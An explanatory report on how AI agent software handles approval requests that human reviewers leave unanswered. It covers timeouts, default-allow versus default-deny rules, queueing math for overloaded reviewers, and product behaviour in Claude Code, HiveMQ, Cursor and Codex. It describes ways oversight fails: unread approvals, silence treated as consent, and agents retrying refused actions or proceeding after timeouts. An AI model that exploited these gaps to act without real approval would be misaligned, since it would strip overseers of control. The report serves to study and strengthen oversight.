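# When human overseers do not respond to agent approval requests

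## What an approval request is and how it goes unanswered

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on what the model writes. The software can edit files, run commands, send messages or change database records, and an agent may take dozens of these actions to finish one task. Some actions do irreversible damage, so agent software often has the agent pause before a risky action and send a person an approval request, which is a message asking for permission. The person who has to answer it is the reviewer. This safeguard works only if someone reads the request and answers it in time, which does not always happen.

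### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. For that text to lead to action, someone has to write a program around the model, which engineers call the harness. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a cycle in which the harness passes the model a request and gets text back. If the text specifies an action to take, the harness performs it and reports the result to the model, which replies again, and so on until the task is finished.

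Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, gives an example in its documentation. A user asks the model to fix the failing tests in one file. The model's first reply contains a tool call, which is an instruction to run a particular tool, in this case the test suite. The harness runs it and sends back three failures. The model then requests two files, and the harness returns their contents. The third reply contains an edit and another test run, which passes. The fourth is plain text with no tool call, which ends the loop.

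The permission check happens between the tool call and its execution. Joshi treats the model as untrusted, so its reply is "a request, not a decision". In Anthropic's developer kit, the harness compares each call with standing rules. It runs calls that match an allow-rule without asking anyone, and never runs calls to blocked tools. A general permission setting determines whether the other calls that need approval go to a person. If the person says no, the model receives a rejection message instead of the tool's result, and it typically tries something else or reports that it could not proceed.

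The number of approval requests that reach a person depends on the asking threshold, the level of estimated risk above which an agent must ask before it acts. The threshold can be a number, or it can be set by a list of rules, a second model's judgment, or how cautiously the harness reads a command. Joshi argues that because a typed command can do more than it appears to, the harness should run one without asking only if it can read every character exactly as the computer will, and should ask about the rest. This caution produces more false alarms, which are requests about actions that would have done no harm, because the harness also asks about odd but harmless commands. Joshi remarks that one blunt rule, which requires approval whenever a command redirects its input or output, "trains people to click yes".

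It also matters whether anyone can undo the action. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, so the user can restore it. It cannot do this for databases or other remote systems, where Anthropic leaves users to rely on permission rules. Deleting a database table is therefore one of the clearest cases for asking for approval.

### The life of one request

Suppose an agent is tidying a company's database, and at 2:10 a.m. it issues a call to delete a table named `orders_2023`, which looks unused. The harness has no rule allowing deletions, so it has to hold the call while a person decides. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software that agents operate, the system saves the complete call with its parameters and a risk assessment, sends a request to the designated approver, suspends that task and gives the agent an estimated wait. The agent can work on other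 tasks in the meantime. After an approval, the system reloads the saved call and resumes from the same point, so the parameters cannot change while the request waits.

Temporal makes software that keeps long-running programs going through crashes. Its *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* includes a sample program that is told to "Delete all test data from the production database" and pauses for approval. The reviewer answers by sending "approve" or "reject" with the request's identifier. Waiting uses no computing power, so the pause could last for days, but the sample's default is five minutes. If no answer arrives in that time, the program ends with a timeout result and does not run the action.

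The request to delete `orders_2023` can be in any of six states:

| State | How the request gets there | What happens to the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The harness has sent it and no answer has come | On hold |
| Approved | The reviewer allows it | Goes ahead |
| Refused | The reviewer says no | Does not run |
| Escalated | The software passes it, unanswered, to another person or a higher authority | Still on hold |
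| Expired | The time limit runs out with no answer | Depends on the default rule |
| Withdrawn | Someone stops the run, or the agent no longer needs the action | Does not run |

Real systems define the statuses of a request in slightly different ways. Temporal's *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows* adds a status for when a reviewer wants changes. nullplatform's *Approval request lifecycle*, written for a developer platform where users' actions can need approval, separates approval by a person from approval by an automatic policy. It also describes a second time limit, under which an approval lapses if the approved action doesn't start within a set period. nullplatform currently uses this limit for access to secret values.

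A withdrawn request is easy to confuse with a refused one. If a user stops a run while a request is open, Joshi wants the harness to withdraw the request, reject any later answer, and tell the model that nobody refused. One bug Joshi lists is a harness that answers its own open request with "cancel" as it shuts down, which then looks like a person's refusal. This can mislead the model, because a refusal is evidence of what the reviewer wants and a shutdown is not. Joshi would have every refusal message name its source (a person, a rule, or the absence of anyone to ask), because a bare "denied" encourages retries and workarounds. Joshi leaves open whether models still retry a refused action in another form.

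The timeout is how long a request may wait before the software settles it without an answer. The default outcome is a separate choice. Under default-deny, as in Temporal's sample, an unanswered request counts as refused. Under default-allow it counts as approved, so with a five-minute timeout the agent deletes `orders_2023` at quarter past two. Four of the five harnesses in one of Joshi's comparisons have no timeout, so an unanswered request stays pending and the run stalls. Joshi accepts the stall when a person is available to end it, arguing that a timeout followed by a refusal "answers for the person".

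Whichever rule applies, it risks one of two kinds of harm. If an unreviewed action goes ahead, the software deletes the table, a billing job that reads it every month fails, and the company can recover only what its last backup holds. If the action is blocked, the tidying does not happen, and every later step that depends on it waits. OpenAI argues that this second harm is large for its coding agent Codex, because a team of agents cannot stop every few minutes for permission to fetch a web page. OpenAI has a reason to stress this, since it is presenting an automated reviewer that takes over such requests, but the argument seems right for fetching a web page. It is much weaker for deleting `orders_2023`, because waiting until morning only uses some storage space, while a mistaken deletion could lose a year of order records.

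### Four failures behind two log entries

The person responsible for the database opens the log at nine. If it records only a status and a time for each request, they can't tell whether an unanswered request had an absent reviewer or a busy one. They also can't tell an approval that came after the facts had changed from one given without thought.

Human overseers are now often absent because agents run overnight or continuously, which their makers offer as a feature. Anthropic's scheduled tasks for Claude Code start on a timer (hourly, nightly, weekly) or when another program triggers them. They normally run on Anthropic's own servers, so they continue after the user closes the laptop. One suggested use is labeling and assigning new issues every weeknight so that the team finds them sorted in the morning. To keep such runs moving, Anthropic normally starts them in a mode where a classifier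 model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for a person. Some requests still need a human, for example when an action matches a rule that requires asking or when the classifier has blocked the run too many times. The prompt then waits in the session until someone answers it. The run history may show little about what went undone, since "Succeeded" means only that the session ended without a reported failure.

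OpenAI's *Automations* describes a different approach, in which unattended Codex runs never ask for approval if the organisation's policy permits this. A call fails if it needs more access than the sandbox, the restricted area in which the agent may act freely, allows. Without the sandbox, the same setting lets the agent change files and run commands without asking, and OpenAI warns of elevated risk.

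Joshi also wants an unattended run to immediately refuse anything that requires a person and to give the person's absence as the reason, because a request sent to nobody "waits forever". Joshi marks this rule as believed, not tested. To follow it, the harness has to detect whether anyone is there, which is difficult. If it marks a whole conversation as attended because the user typed one message at six in the evening, it will treat everything the agent does there overnight as attended too. Joshi would instead decide this separately for each piece of work, based on the message that started it. That would still give the wrong answer when a user starts a long job and goes to bed.

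A request that goes unanswered because the reviewer is busy looks the same in the log as one the reviewer neglected. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an example with two Codex agents. One is preparing a sales report and needs to know which time zone defines the business day. The other is writing a shop's checkout and needs to know whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have stopped until the same person replies. In the paper's mathematical model, the person is free in any given period with probability $a$ and answers at most one question per period. A lone request then waits $1/a$ periods on average, and it outlasts a timeout of $T$ periods with probability $(1-a)^T$. If the person is free one period in four and the timeout is four periods, about 32% of requests ($0.75^4$) would expire even with no neglect and no queue.

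The model excludes $a = 0$, the case of an absent reviewer. This matters in practice because a longer timeout gets some requests answered when the reviewer is busy, but none when the reviewer is absent. Wang and colleagues study requests for missing information rather than permission. An agent can sometimes find a missing fact in old records and withdraw its question, but it cannot find the reviewer's consent there, so approval requests are probably harder to clear.

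An answer can also arrive but be out of date. Suppose the reviewer approves the deletion at nine because nothing uses `orders_2023`. That was true at ten past two, but at eight a colleague set up a new report that uses the table. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives an accounting example in which someone approves an invoice payment and the company then blocks the vendor. It proposes tying each approval to the state of the task when the approval is given, and allowing it to be used only once. The change in the vendor's status would then void the approval, and a retry could not reuse it.

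*Approved Too Late* (2026) measures how quickly approvals go stale in five simulated environments where software adjusts its own configuration. With the same delay in all five, the share of verdicts that changed ranged from 5.3% to 48.4%. The approver was a language model, so the percentages do not carry over to people, but the ninefold spread means that an approval's age is a poor guide to whether it still holds. Shortening the timeout helps somewhat, but a harness can be sure an approval still holds only if it checks the facts again just before acting.

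A reviewer may also approve requests without reading them. For example, a reviewer sits down at nine, finds forty requests, and approves them all in two minutes. The log then shows that every request was answered. Unread approvals belong in this section because overload can cause them as well as unanswered requests, though they could also reasonably be classed as an interface design problem. A reviewer with more requests than time can leave some unanswered or answer them all without reading, and discouraging one habit encourages the other. A manager who counts expired requests, for instance, gives the reviewer a reason to click faster.

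*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that if a person's approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its configuration states. It adds that the effectiveness of human approval varies with interface design, familiarity and time as well as workload, so a short queue does not guarantee effective review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, likewise concludes from earlier research on permissions and security warnings that showing people a prompt does not ensure that they understand it.

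An organisation can't tell from the status field alone whether a reviewer read a request before approving it. *Agent Reliability Profiles* suggests recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and planting faulty proposals in the queue to test whether reviewers notice them. The software blocks the planted proposals before they can take effect. The choice between default-deny and default-allow makes no difference when a reviewer approves a request unread, because both rules apply only when the timeout runs out. Here the reviewer has answered, so the harness deletes the table.

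## How requests outrun the people who answer them

Requests pile up when agents send them faster than reviewers can answer them. They also pile up when reviewers are fast enough on average, because requests arrive unevenly and some take longer to answer. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the size of both effects.

### One reviewer below full load

The arrival rate, $\lambda$, is the number of requests that agents send per hour. The service rate, $\mu$, is the number one reviewer can answer per hour when never idle. Utilisation is the arrival rate divided by the service rate, $\rho = \lambda/\mu$, or $\lambda/(c\mu)$ for a team of $c$ reviewers. A reviewer who takes a minute per request on average has a service rate of 60 an hour, so utilisation is 50% when 30 requests arrive per hour.

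Little's law connects the number of open requests with the time they stay open. Over a long enough period, the average number open, $L$, equals the arrival rate times the average time $W$ from sending to answer:

$$L = \lambda W$$

If 30 requests arrive in an hour and each stays open for two minutes, one request is open on average. This relationship, Little's law, holds regardless of what order the reviewer handles requests in or how irregularly they arrive.

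With two more assumptions, it also gives the wait. Suppose requests arrive at random, independently of each other, and answer times follow an exponential distribution, so that the time a reviewer has already spent on a request is no guide to how much longer it will take. A new request then finds $L$ others ahead of it on average. Each needs a minute, so the new one waits $W_q = L$ minutes before the reviewer starts on it, and stays open for $W_q + 1$ minutes in total. The arrival rate per minute is $\rho$, because the reviewer can answer one a minute. Little's law therefore becomes $W_q = \rho(W_q + 1)$, which gives

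$$W_q = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \text{ minutes.}$$

| Utilisation | Requests per hour | Mean wait | Average number waiting | Share waiting over five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 1 minute | 0.5 | 4% |
| 80% | 48 | 4 minutes | 3.2 | 29% |
| 90% | 54 | 9 minutes | 8.1 | 55% |
| 95% | 57 | 19 minutes | 18 | 74% |

(The last column is for a queue with no timeout. If requests expired after five minutes, the queue would be shorter and fewer of them would wait that long.)

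Going from 54 requests an hour to 57 more than doubles the wait. A reviewer can't save idle minutes for later, and at 95% utilisation an average hour has only three spare minutes for clearing a backlog. The waits would be half as long if every answer took exactly one minute, and longer if requests came in bunches. In either case, they still rise steeply near 100% utilisation, so an organisation that wants its reviewers to be busy nearly all the time has to accept long waits.

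### Fifty agents and two reviewers

If 50 agents each send three requests an hour to two reviewers who can each answer 60 an hour, 150 requests arrive every hour and the reviewers can answer at most 120. Utilisation is 125%, and if this continues, at least 20% of requests will go unanswered. No choice of timeout can reduce that share unless the reviewers speed up by reading less.

The timeout changes how old requests are when they are answered. Suppose the reviewers work in order of arrival. With no timeout, the backlog reaches 240 after eight hours, and a request sent then waits two hours. With a five-minute timeout, the backlog grows for about 25 minutes, until the oldest request is five minutes old. After that, the reviewers are always working on requests that are about to expire. They answer 120 an hour, and the other 30 expire. With a one-hour timeout, the same thing happens after five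 hours, but each answered request is nearly an hour old, and the facts behind it have had longer to change. The longer timeout is useful only if the overload is temporary. If it ends within those five hours, no requests expire.

Reviewers could instead take the newest request first. They would then reach a request only after clearing everything that arrived after it. If 2.5 requests arrive per minute and reviewers answer two, the chance of a request being answered is 2/2.5, or 80%, and answered requests wait only two minutes on average. The other 20% are never answered. For approvals, this looks better than order of arrival, since reviewers answer the same number of requests using more recent information. But chance determines which requests go unanswered, so a request to delete `orders_2023` is as likely to be missed as a request to fetch a web page.

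When reviewers answer requests in order of priority, which ones go unanswered depends less on luck. If 30 of the 150 hourly requests are high-risk and reviewers always take those first, the high-risk requests wait about 40 seconds on average. The reviewers then have time for 90 of the 120 routine requests. The other 30 go unanswered, which is still 20% of all requests, but all of them are routine.

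This works only if something sorts the requests correctly, and agents seem to be bad at it. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) quotes an engineer at Anthropic whose agents all sound equally desperate. The engineer compares them to children, one of whom is as insistent about opening a juice box as another is about a bleeding finger. According to Hochstein, the agents cannot judge when an interruption is worth it because they have no good model of what the engineer is doing. If the harness relied on the agents' own urgency ratings and they marked 130 of the 150 requests as urgent, the urgent queue would be overloaded too. The risk level has to come from somewhere else, such as a rule that gives every deletion the highest level.

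These figures apply to agents that keep sending 150 requests an hour, which they can do if they take up other work while a request is open. Many agents instead stop until they get an answer, which slows the flow of requests. The reviewers can still answer at most 120 an hour, or 2.4 per agent, so each agent gets an answer every 25 minutes at best. Between answers, it works for 20 minutes and waits for at least five. No request expires in this case, but the 20% shortfall remains, because the agents spend at least a fifth of their time waiting.

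### Bursts and nights

Most requests can go unanswered even when average utilisation is well below 100%. Suppose the 50 agents all start the same software upgrade at once, and each needs permission to change a settings file. Fifty requests arrive within a minute. The two reviewers can answer more than twice that many in an hour, but these fifty take them 25 minutes. With a five-minute timeout, they answer about ten and the other forty expire.

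Nights produce the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose only ten agents send 30 requests an hour between them around the clock, and the two reviewers work from nine to five. The agents send 720 requests a day and the reviewers can answer 960, so utilisation is 75%. If the requests arrived evenly over the reviewers' hours, the mean wait would be under a minute and a half. Because the agents also work overnight, 480 requests are waiting at nine in the morning. If the reviewers answer requests in order of arrival, one sent at nine waits four hours, and they do not clear the backlog until 2:20 pm. With a one-hour timeout they catch up quickly, but only because the 450 requests sent between 5 pm and 8 am, more than 60% of the day's total, have expired.

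Adding a third reviewer to the day shift would not help with those 450 requests. A few hours of evening cover would get some of them answered, even though it adds much less capacity. An organisation that plans cover from a daily average will miss this difference.

### Requests that leave the queue

Abandonment means that a request leaves the queue without an answer, as when it expires or is withdrawn. A reviewer can also abandon a request by opening it, failing to work out what the requested action would do, and closing it again.

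The standard tool for queues of this kind is the Erlang-A model, which call centres use to plan for callers who hang up. It is named after the Danish telephone engineer A. K. Erlang, and the A stands for abandonment. Each waiting request has a random amount of patience, with a mean of $1/\theta$, and leaves if its patience runs out before a reviewer gets to it. If $L_q$ requests are waiting on average, they leave at a rate of $\theta L_q$. In the long run, arrivals must balance answers and departures:

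$$\lambda = \text{answers per hour} + \theta L_q$$

The backlog from 50 agents would grow for as long as they kept sending requests if none were abandoned, but abandonment stops the growth once enough requests are leaving for reviewers to keep up with the rest. If mean patience is an hour, about 30 requests are typically waiting and 20% leave unanswered. If it is five minutes, only about three are typically waiting, but 26% leave. The loss is higher in the second case because the queue sometimes empties and leaves a reviewer idle. A supervisor who sees only three open requests might reasonably think the team is coping, even though more than a quarter of requests go unanswered. To tell whether the team is keeping up, the supervisor also needs a count of abandoned requests.

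In the 50-agent example, when reviewers worked in order of arrival and requests timed out after exactly an hour, the answered requests were nearly an hour old. With random patience averaging an hour, they are only about 13 minutes old, because some requests leave early and make room for the rest. An agent that promptly withdraws a request it no longer needs therefore shortens waits more than a timeout does, because a timeout removes only requests that are already old.

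A request that expires in the queue takes none of the reviewers' time, but one that a reviewer opens and gives up on takes a minute that could have gone to another. If one in ten of the requests they open is too confusing to answer, the two reviewers produce 108 answers an hour instead of 120, and the share unanswered rises from 20% to 28%.

Retries make the overload look worse than it is. If the harness resends every expired request once, the 150 requests an hour grow to about 217, and the reviewers still answer only 120. In the log, 45% of requests then fail, although 80% of the original requests eventually get an answer.

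### How many agents one person can run

People who control several robots face the same limit, and robotics researchers call the number of robots that one operator can keep going the fan-out. A simple estimate needs only two durations:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{time a robot works unattended}}{\text{time one interaction takes}} + 1$$

The operator attends to one robot while all the others work. If an agent runs for 20 minutes between requests and each answer takes a minute, the fan-out is 21. Two reviewers can therefore keep 42 agents busy, eight fewer than the 50 in the example.

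That is a maximum, because requests from different agents can overlap. The reviewer may also need time to remember what an agent was doing, which counts as interaction time. If remembering takes two minutes and answering takes one, the fan-out drops from 21 to below eight. Waiting in the queue also limits how many agents are worth running, even though it takes none of the reviewer's time. With a mean wait of four minutes, one reviewer can handle 48 requests an hour, or 16 agents, but keeping the mean wait to one minute lowers the limit to ten agents.

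Better agents work unattended for longer, so one person can supervise more of them. Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude Code generally completed around 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier. If each action takes the same time, that nearly doubles the number of agents one person can supervise. But the reviewer's load falls only if the number of agents stays the same, and people who find that they can run more agents tend to start more.

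### Anthropic's study of its own staff

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic, which makes agents, were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. They call human attention "the bottleneck for agent output". They drew on employment records, AI usage logs, calendars, surveys, internal messages and interviews with 17 employees.

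*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean-language summary by PyTorchKR, explains how the hours were counted. Agent time covers only sessions that an employee started directly. It includes the time of subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts to do part of its task, and excludes any wait longer than 30 minutes. Employee time is headcount multiplied by 40 hours a week. A ratio of six means 240 agent-hours per employee per week, or six agents running throughout office hours, or about one and a half running day and night. If employees worked 60 hours a week, the ratio would be four. The research organisation's ratio was much higher, at 19 to 1. Agent-hours do not translate directly into requests, because a subagent may report to another agent and never interrupt a person.

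To estimate how long the agents' output would take to read, the researchers converted it into words, at 0.75 words per token (the unit of text that a model produces), and assumed that a person reads 250 words a minute. According to Hochstein, reading a week's output would take 12 hours for a person in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who spent 40 hours reading would get through about 9% of that week's output.

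Nobody has to read all of it, because much of an agent's output is code that tests will check or intermediate work that no one needs to see. The figure of 424 hours is therefore far too high as a measure of the approval workload, but it is better evidence of the effort needed to answer a request well. If a reviewer needs to know what an agent has been doing to judge one command, there is now far more context than anyone can read, and the one-minute answer in the examples above looks optimistic.

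The study's most quoted figure, 80%, has circulated in two versions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in the Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input. In the article's short description, the figure is 80% of session delays. The difference matters because people could cause 80% of the delays in sessions that hardly ever stall. The figure is almost certainly a share of session time, which is how PyTorchKR and Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, report it. That reading also fits Hochstein's remark that the agents spend more time waiting for people than working.

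Even on that reading, the figure is weak evidence of a queue. An agent that works for two minutes and then waits eight while its user reads the result and types a reply is waiting 80% of the time, even if it is the user's only agent. An agent that works from eight to ten in the evening and then waits until eight the next morning spends 83% of the session waiting because its user is asleep. (PyTorchKR does not say whether the 30-minute limit on waits also applies to the 80%.) To reach 80% through queueing alone, with 20 minutes of work between requests and one-minute answers, a single reviewer would need about 100 agents. Anthropic's employees may be overloaded, and the interviews suggest that some of them feel they are, but the 80% probably comes more from reading, meetings and sleep than from queueing. It also includes time spent waiting for the next instruction rather than for an approval.

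Employees have responded by spending more of their effort on managing agents, which the study calls meta-work. It includes writing plans for groups of agents, having one agent check another's output, and building screens to monitor them all. Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study. Hochstein reports that the infrastructure department had the highest share, 29%. These figures are rough because they come from an automatic classifier that sorted a sample of 2,000 one-line session summaries, and they measure sessions rather than working hours. Some meta-work reduces the rate at which requests reach people. One employee, for instance, had an agent triage requests from other agents. But meta-work also takes time that the same person could spend answering requests, and the study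 does not establish whether it saves more attention than it uses.

Anthropic has an interest in showing that its agents do a lot of work, and it published charts and totals without the underlying data, so outsiders cannot check them. It is also an extreme case, since its staff build these systems and are under pressure to use them for everything. The direction of the finding is still believable, because a company with strong reasons to remove the human bottleneck has not managed to do so.

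### Whether an idle agent is a loss

Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. This is a fair objection to treating waiting time as waste. An idle employee still draws a salary, whereas an agent waiting for an answer may use no computing power. When reviewers are the bottleneck, extra agent activity does not produce more finished work. Two reviewers can keep 42 agents going, so an organisation that runs 50 loses no output from the idle time of the other eight, and making them busier would only lengthen the queue.

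The same reasoning applies to nights. Suppose the ten agents in the earlier example stop at their first unanswered request after five o'clock. At nine the reviewers find ten requests instead of 480 and clear them in about five minutes. Each agent has lost nearly 16 hours, but if it can do the same work during the day, the organisation may not notice. A night reviewer at 50 dollars an hour would cost 800 dollars, or about 1.70 dollars for each of the 480 requests the agents would then send. That is worth paying only if an average overnight delay costs the organisation more, which it surely doesn't when the agents are tidying a database.

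Waiting can cause a real loss when a task needs many approvals one after another. For example, a data migration might stop for permission every 20 minutes, twelve times in all. With a reviewer at hand, it takes a little over four hours. If it starts at four in the afternoon, it gets two or three approvals before the reviewer goes home and finishes at about noon the next day, which is too late if customers need the new system at eight. The loss depends on when someone needs the result, so the share of time that agents spend waiting is a poor guide to it. Letting agents wait also makes sense only if the request is still open when the reviewer arrives, and software with a five-minute timeout will have settled it long before then.

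## What agent software does when the time limit passes

Suppose it is 2:15 a.m., the five-minute timeout has run out, and the harness still holds the call to delete `orders_2023`. It can keep waiting, refuse the deletion, skip it for now, go ahead with it, ask someone else, or let a model decide. Whoever configured the software chose one of these rules, perhaps by leaving the default in place. The rule determines what happens to the table and usually also what message the harness returns to the agent, which affects what the agent tries next.

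### Six rules for an unanswered request

Agent software can wait indefinitely, with no timeout. In Anthropic's developer kit, the function that sends a request to the user can stay open for as long as necessary, and the agent receives nothing until the function returns. If the program can't keep running that long, it can save the session, exit, and resume later. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, advises against approval steps with no timeout or escalation path, because the agent stalls when no reviewer is available.

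If the rule is to refuse, the agent usually gets a denial message, much as if a person had said no. Claude Code refuses immediately when a script starts it and nobody is at the keyboard. According to Anthropic, from version 2.1.302 such a run denies every call that needs approval, unless the developer has chosen another permission mode or supplied an allow-rule or some other way to approve calls. The agent then continues with whatever it is still allowed to do. OpenClaw, an agent that runs commands on its user's own computer, has a separate setting for when no approval screen is reachable. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, version 2026.6.9 blocks the command by default, but the owner can set it to run the command instead.

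Some software asks again before it refuses. A sample program for Microsoft's Agent Framework, from autumn 2026, gives the user five seconds to type yes or no and asks up to five times. It treats a "no" as an immediate refusal, and it also refuses after five silences or unintelligible answers. Its author kept the times short for a live demonstration. Retries like these help someone who mistyped or looked away, but not a reviewer who is asleep, because they end within 25 seconds.

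Skipping makes sense for agents that repeat the same job. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* describes agents that monitor industrial equipment in cycles, each started by a timer or another trigger. After a timeout, "reject" cancels the action, whereas "skip" only leaves it out of the current cycle. If the same conditions persist, the agent can presumably propose the action again in the next cycle, using newer sensor readings. The reviewer may then get a similar request every cycle. HiveMQ warns that if the timeout is longer than the interval between cycles, requests from several cycles can queue up.

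Other products proceed without an answer. HiveMQ's "continue" rule runs the action as if a person had approved it. Two coding agents do something similar with plans, which they show to the user before writing any code. Cognition's *Interactive Planning* says that its agent, Devin, waits 30 seconds for feedback and then starts work, unless the user has changed this or clicked "Wait for my approval". Google's agent, Jules, approves its own plan after a while if the user navigates away. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* doesn't give the length of the timer, but presents it as saving the user from having to "babysit".

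AWS explains how to set up escalation with Step Functions, its service for running multi-step programs. The step that waits for approval has a time limit. When the limit passes, the program moves to another step, which notifies a second reviewer or a manager or falls back to a safe outcome, "typically blocking the operation". The last person in the chain may not respond either, so escalation still needs one of the other rules as a backup.

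Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* has sample code for an expense claim, with a reminder after four hours, escalation after 24, and a timeout of seven days. The reminder and escalation steps only print a message, so the developer has to write the code that contacts a manager. One sample handles the timeout by stopping with an error if the approval comes back empty, but the basic sample has no such check. If an expired wait does return an empty approval, as that check implies, a program copied from the basic sample would pay expenses nobody approved.

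An automated reviewer usually handles requests from the start, rather than stepping in after a person fails to respond. In Google's Jules, the reviewer is closer to a fallback. Since January 2026, a second agent has criticised and revised every plan that doesn't need human approval, which cut task failures by 9.5% according to Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026). A failed task is different from a harmful one, so this is only weak evidence about safety. (A later section covers how well automated reviewers catch harmful actions.) An automated reviewer can also fail to answer, so the software needs a rule for that case. Claude Code denies the action if Anthropic's server returns no verdict.

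### Actions, plans and questions

Most products that proceed without a response do so for plans or questions rather than individual actions. Claude Code, for instance, has a tool that lets the agent ask the user to choose from a few options. In 2026 Anthropic changed the tool so that the agent continued if the user didn't answer. Thariq, the Anthropic developer who maintains the tool, explained that questions had been unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and apologised for not making the change optional or announcing it. Anthropic then turned the timeout off by default. Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* found that if a user turns the timeout back on, the agent takes whichever option is selected on screen when time runs out.

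Thariq added that the tool was never meant as a safety gate, although some users had come to rely on it as one. Their reliance is understandable, because when an agent asks which of three old tables it should remove, the answer works as permission to remove it. A timeout that picks the highlighted table therefore allows the deletion by default, unless a separate permission check stops it.

OpenAI's Codex goes further by letting the model set the time limit on its own question. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026) reports that a planning question may include an optional field that lets the software resolve the question automatically after a given interval, commonly 60 seconds. Users can instruct Codex to leave the field out, but some report that it still appears. Mercer, a pen name used by the software vendor Aident, recommends a small program that deletes the field before the question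 reaches the screen. As of 31 July 2026, Codex had no ordinary setting to turn the behaviour off.

Cursor, another coding tool, gives users 15 seconds to approve a switch between working modes, such as from planning to editing. A reply in *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a thread on its support forum, confirms the limit.

| Product and request | Timeout | Result of silence | Who can change it | Version or date |
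|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveMQ, built-in rule | 5 minutes | Action runs | The customer's own settings override it | Undated |
| HiveMQ, "controlled" example | 10 minutes | Refused | Whoever configures the agent | Undated |
| Claude Code, calls in scripted runs with no mode set | None | Refused at once | Developer | 2.1.302 |
| Claude Code, questions | None by default | Waits | Each user | 2026 |
| AWS guidance | Set by the developer | Escalated, then typically blocked | Developer | Undated |
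| Temporal sample | 5 minutes | Ends without running | Developer | October 2026 |
| Cloudflare sample with timeout check | 7 days | Stops with an error | Developer | August 2026 |
| Microsoft Agent Framework sample | 5 seconds, five times | Refused | Developer | Autumn 2026 |
| OpenClaw, no approval screen reachable | Not applicable | Refused by default | Owner of the computer | 2026.6.9 |
| Devin, plans | 30 seconds | Plan goes ahead | User | Undated |
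| Jules, plans | Length not published | Plan goes ahead | Not documented | Undated; second agent added January 2026 |
| Codex, planning questions | 60 seconds, if the model sets a limit | Codex picks an answer | No ordinary setting | July 2026 |
| Cursor, mode switches | 15 seconds | Refused | User can approve all switches in advance | 3.14.7 |

These defaults change quickly, as Claude Code's questions did, so an organisation should test the version it has installed.

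### HiveMQ's settings

HiveMQ is the only product in the table that by default performs the action when no one responds. This default applies only after someone turns approval on, because a new HiveMQ agent doesn't ask for approval. The administrator then assigns actions to one of three lanes. Actions in the autonomous lane run without approval, while those in the supervised and controlled lanes wait for a person. According to the description of the controlled lane, the agent acts only after explicit approval, and the action doesn't run if the request expires.

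The procedure for expired requests appears to conflict with that description. The software first looks for a timeout rule on the individual action, then on the lane, then on the whole agent. If it finds none, it uses the built-in rule and continues after five minutes. The agent-wide rule also defaults to "continue". For controlled actions, HiveMQ tells administrators to set the lane's rule to "reject", but the field is optional. If an administrator puts deletions in the controlled lane and leaves the field blank, the lookup order implies that an unanswered deletion will run, even though the lane's description implies that it won't. Administrators should set "reject" explicitly, as HiveMQ's own examples do, and then test the setting by letting a harmless request expire.

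HiveMQ's advice about nights is also inconsistent. In one place it suggests notifying someone on call, running the agent only during staffed hours, or using a short timeout with "continue", the last only for actions that can tolerate running without approval. In another, it suggests a short timeout with "continue" for the controlled lane and omits that restriction. Under that advice, an action important enough to need explicit approval would run without it when nobody is there to object.

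The wording of a request can make silence more likely. In one HiveMQ example, before the agent changes an alarm threshold, the software sends the reviewer the message "I adjusted the threshold", followed by the old and new values and "Was this appropriate?" A reviewer who reads this literally will think the change has already happened and that the answer can wait. After five minutes without a reply, the change goes through.

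### Silence reported as an answer

Some software tells the agent that the user made a decision when the user did nothing. Cursor did this with its agent's questions for part of 2026. *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* (DevinBaillie, 2026) describes a test in which a user left eight sets of questions unanswered. Each time, after a delay of between 18 minutes and more than three hours, the agent received the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have". On an earlier night, the delay had been 44 seconds. Cursor's staff traced the fault to dropped connections. When the connection between the editor and the server sat idle for too long and closed, the open question resolved to an empty answer, which the software treated as a skip. This could happen while the user was typing.

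The agents acted on the message. Another user in the same thread woke a sleeping computer and found the questions still on screen, but the agent had already finished the job using default answers. In *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code*, staff acknowledged a related fault in early 2026, where the agent kept running after its planning questions timed out. Users who answered carefully were especially likely to be affected by timeouts. *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions* describes sessions with up to ten questions at once, some of which needed investigation, and a timeout that discarded the answers already written.

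With mode switches, the same kind of mislabelling caused the opposite error. In *Switch Timer is useless*, a user told the agent to start coding but didn't click the approval before it expired. The agent then received a message that the user had rejected the switch and that it should not try again, so it stayed in planning mode, unable to edit any code.

From version 3.10, Cursor made questions wait for an answer, but it didn't add a separate message for timeouts, and false rejections of mode switches still occurred in version 3.14.7. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex reports timeouts separately from denials, at least for its automated reviewer, and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. The same wording would suit a human reviewer who didn't answer, and it would take almost no work to add.

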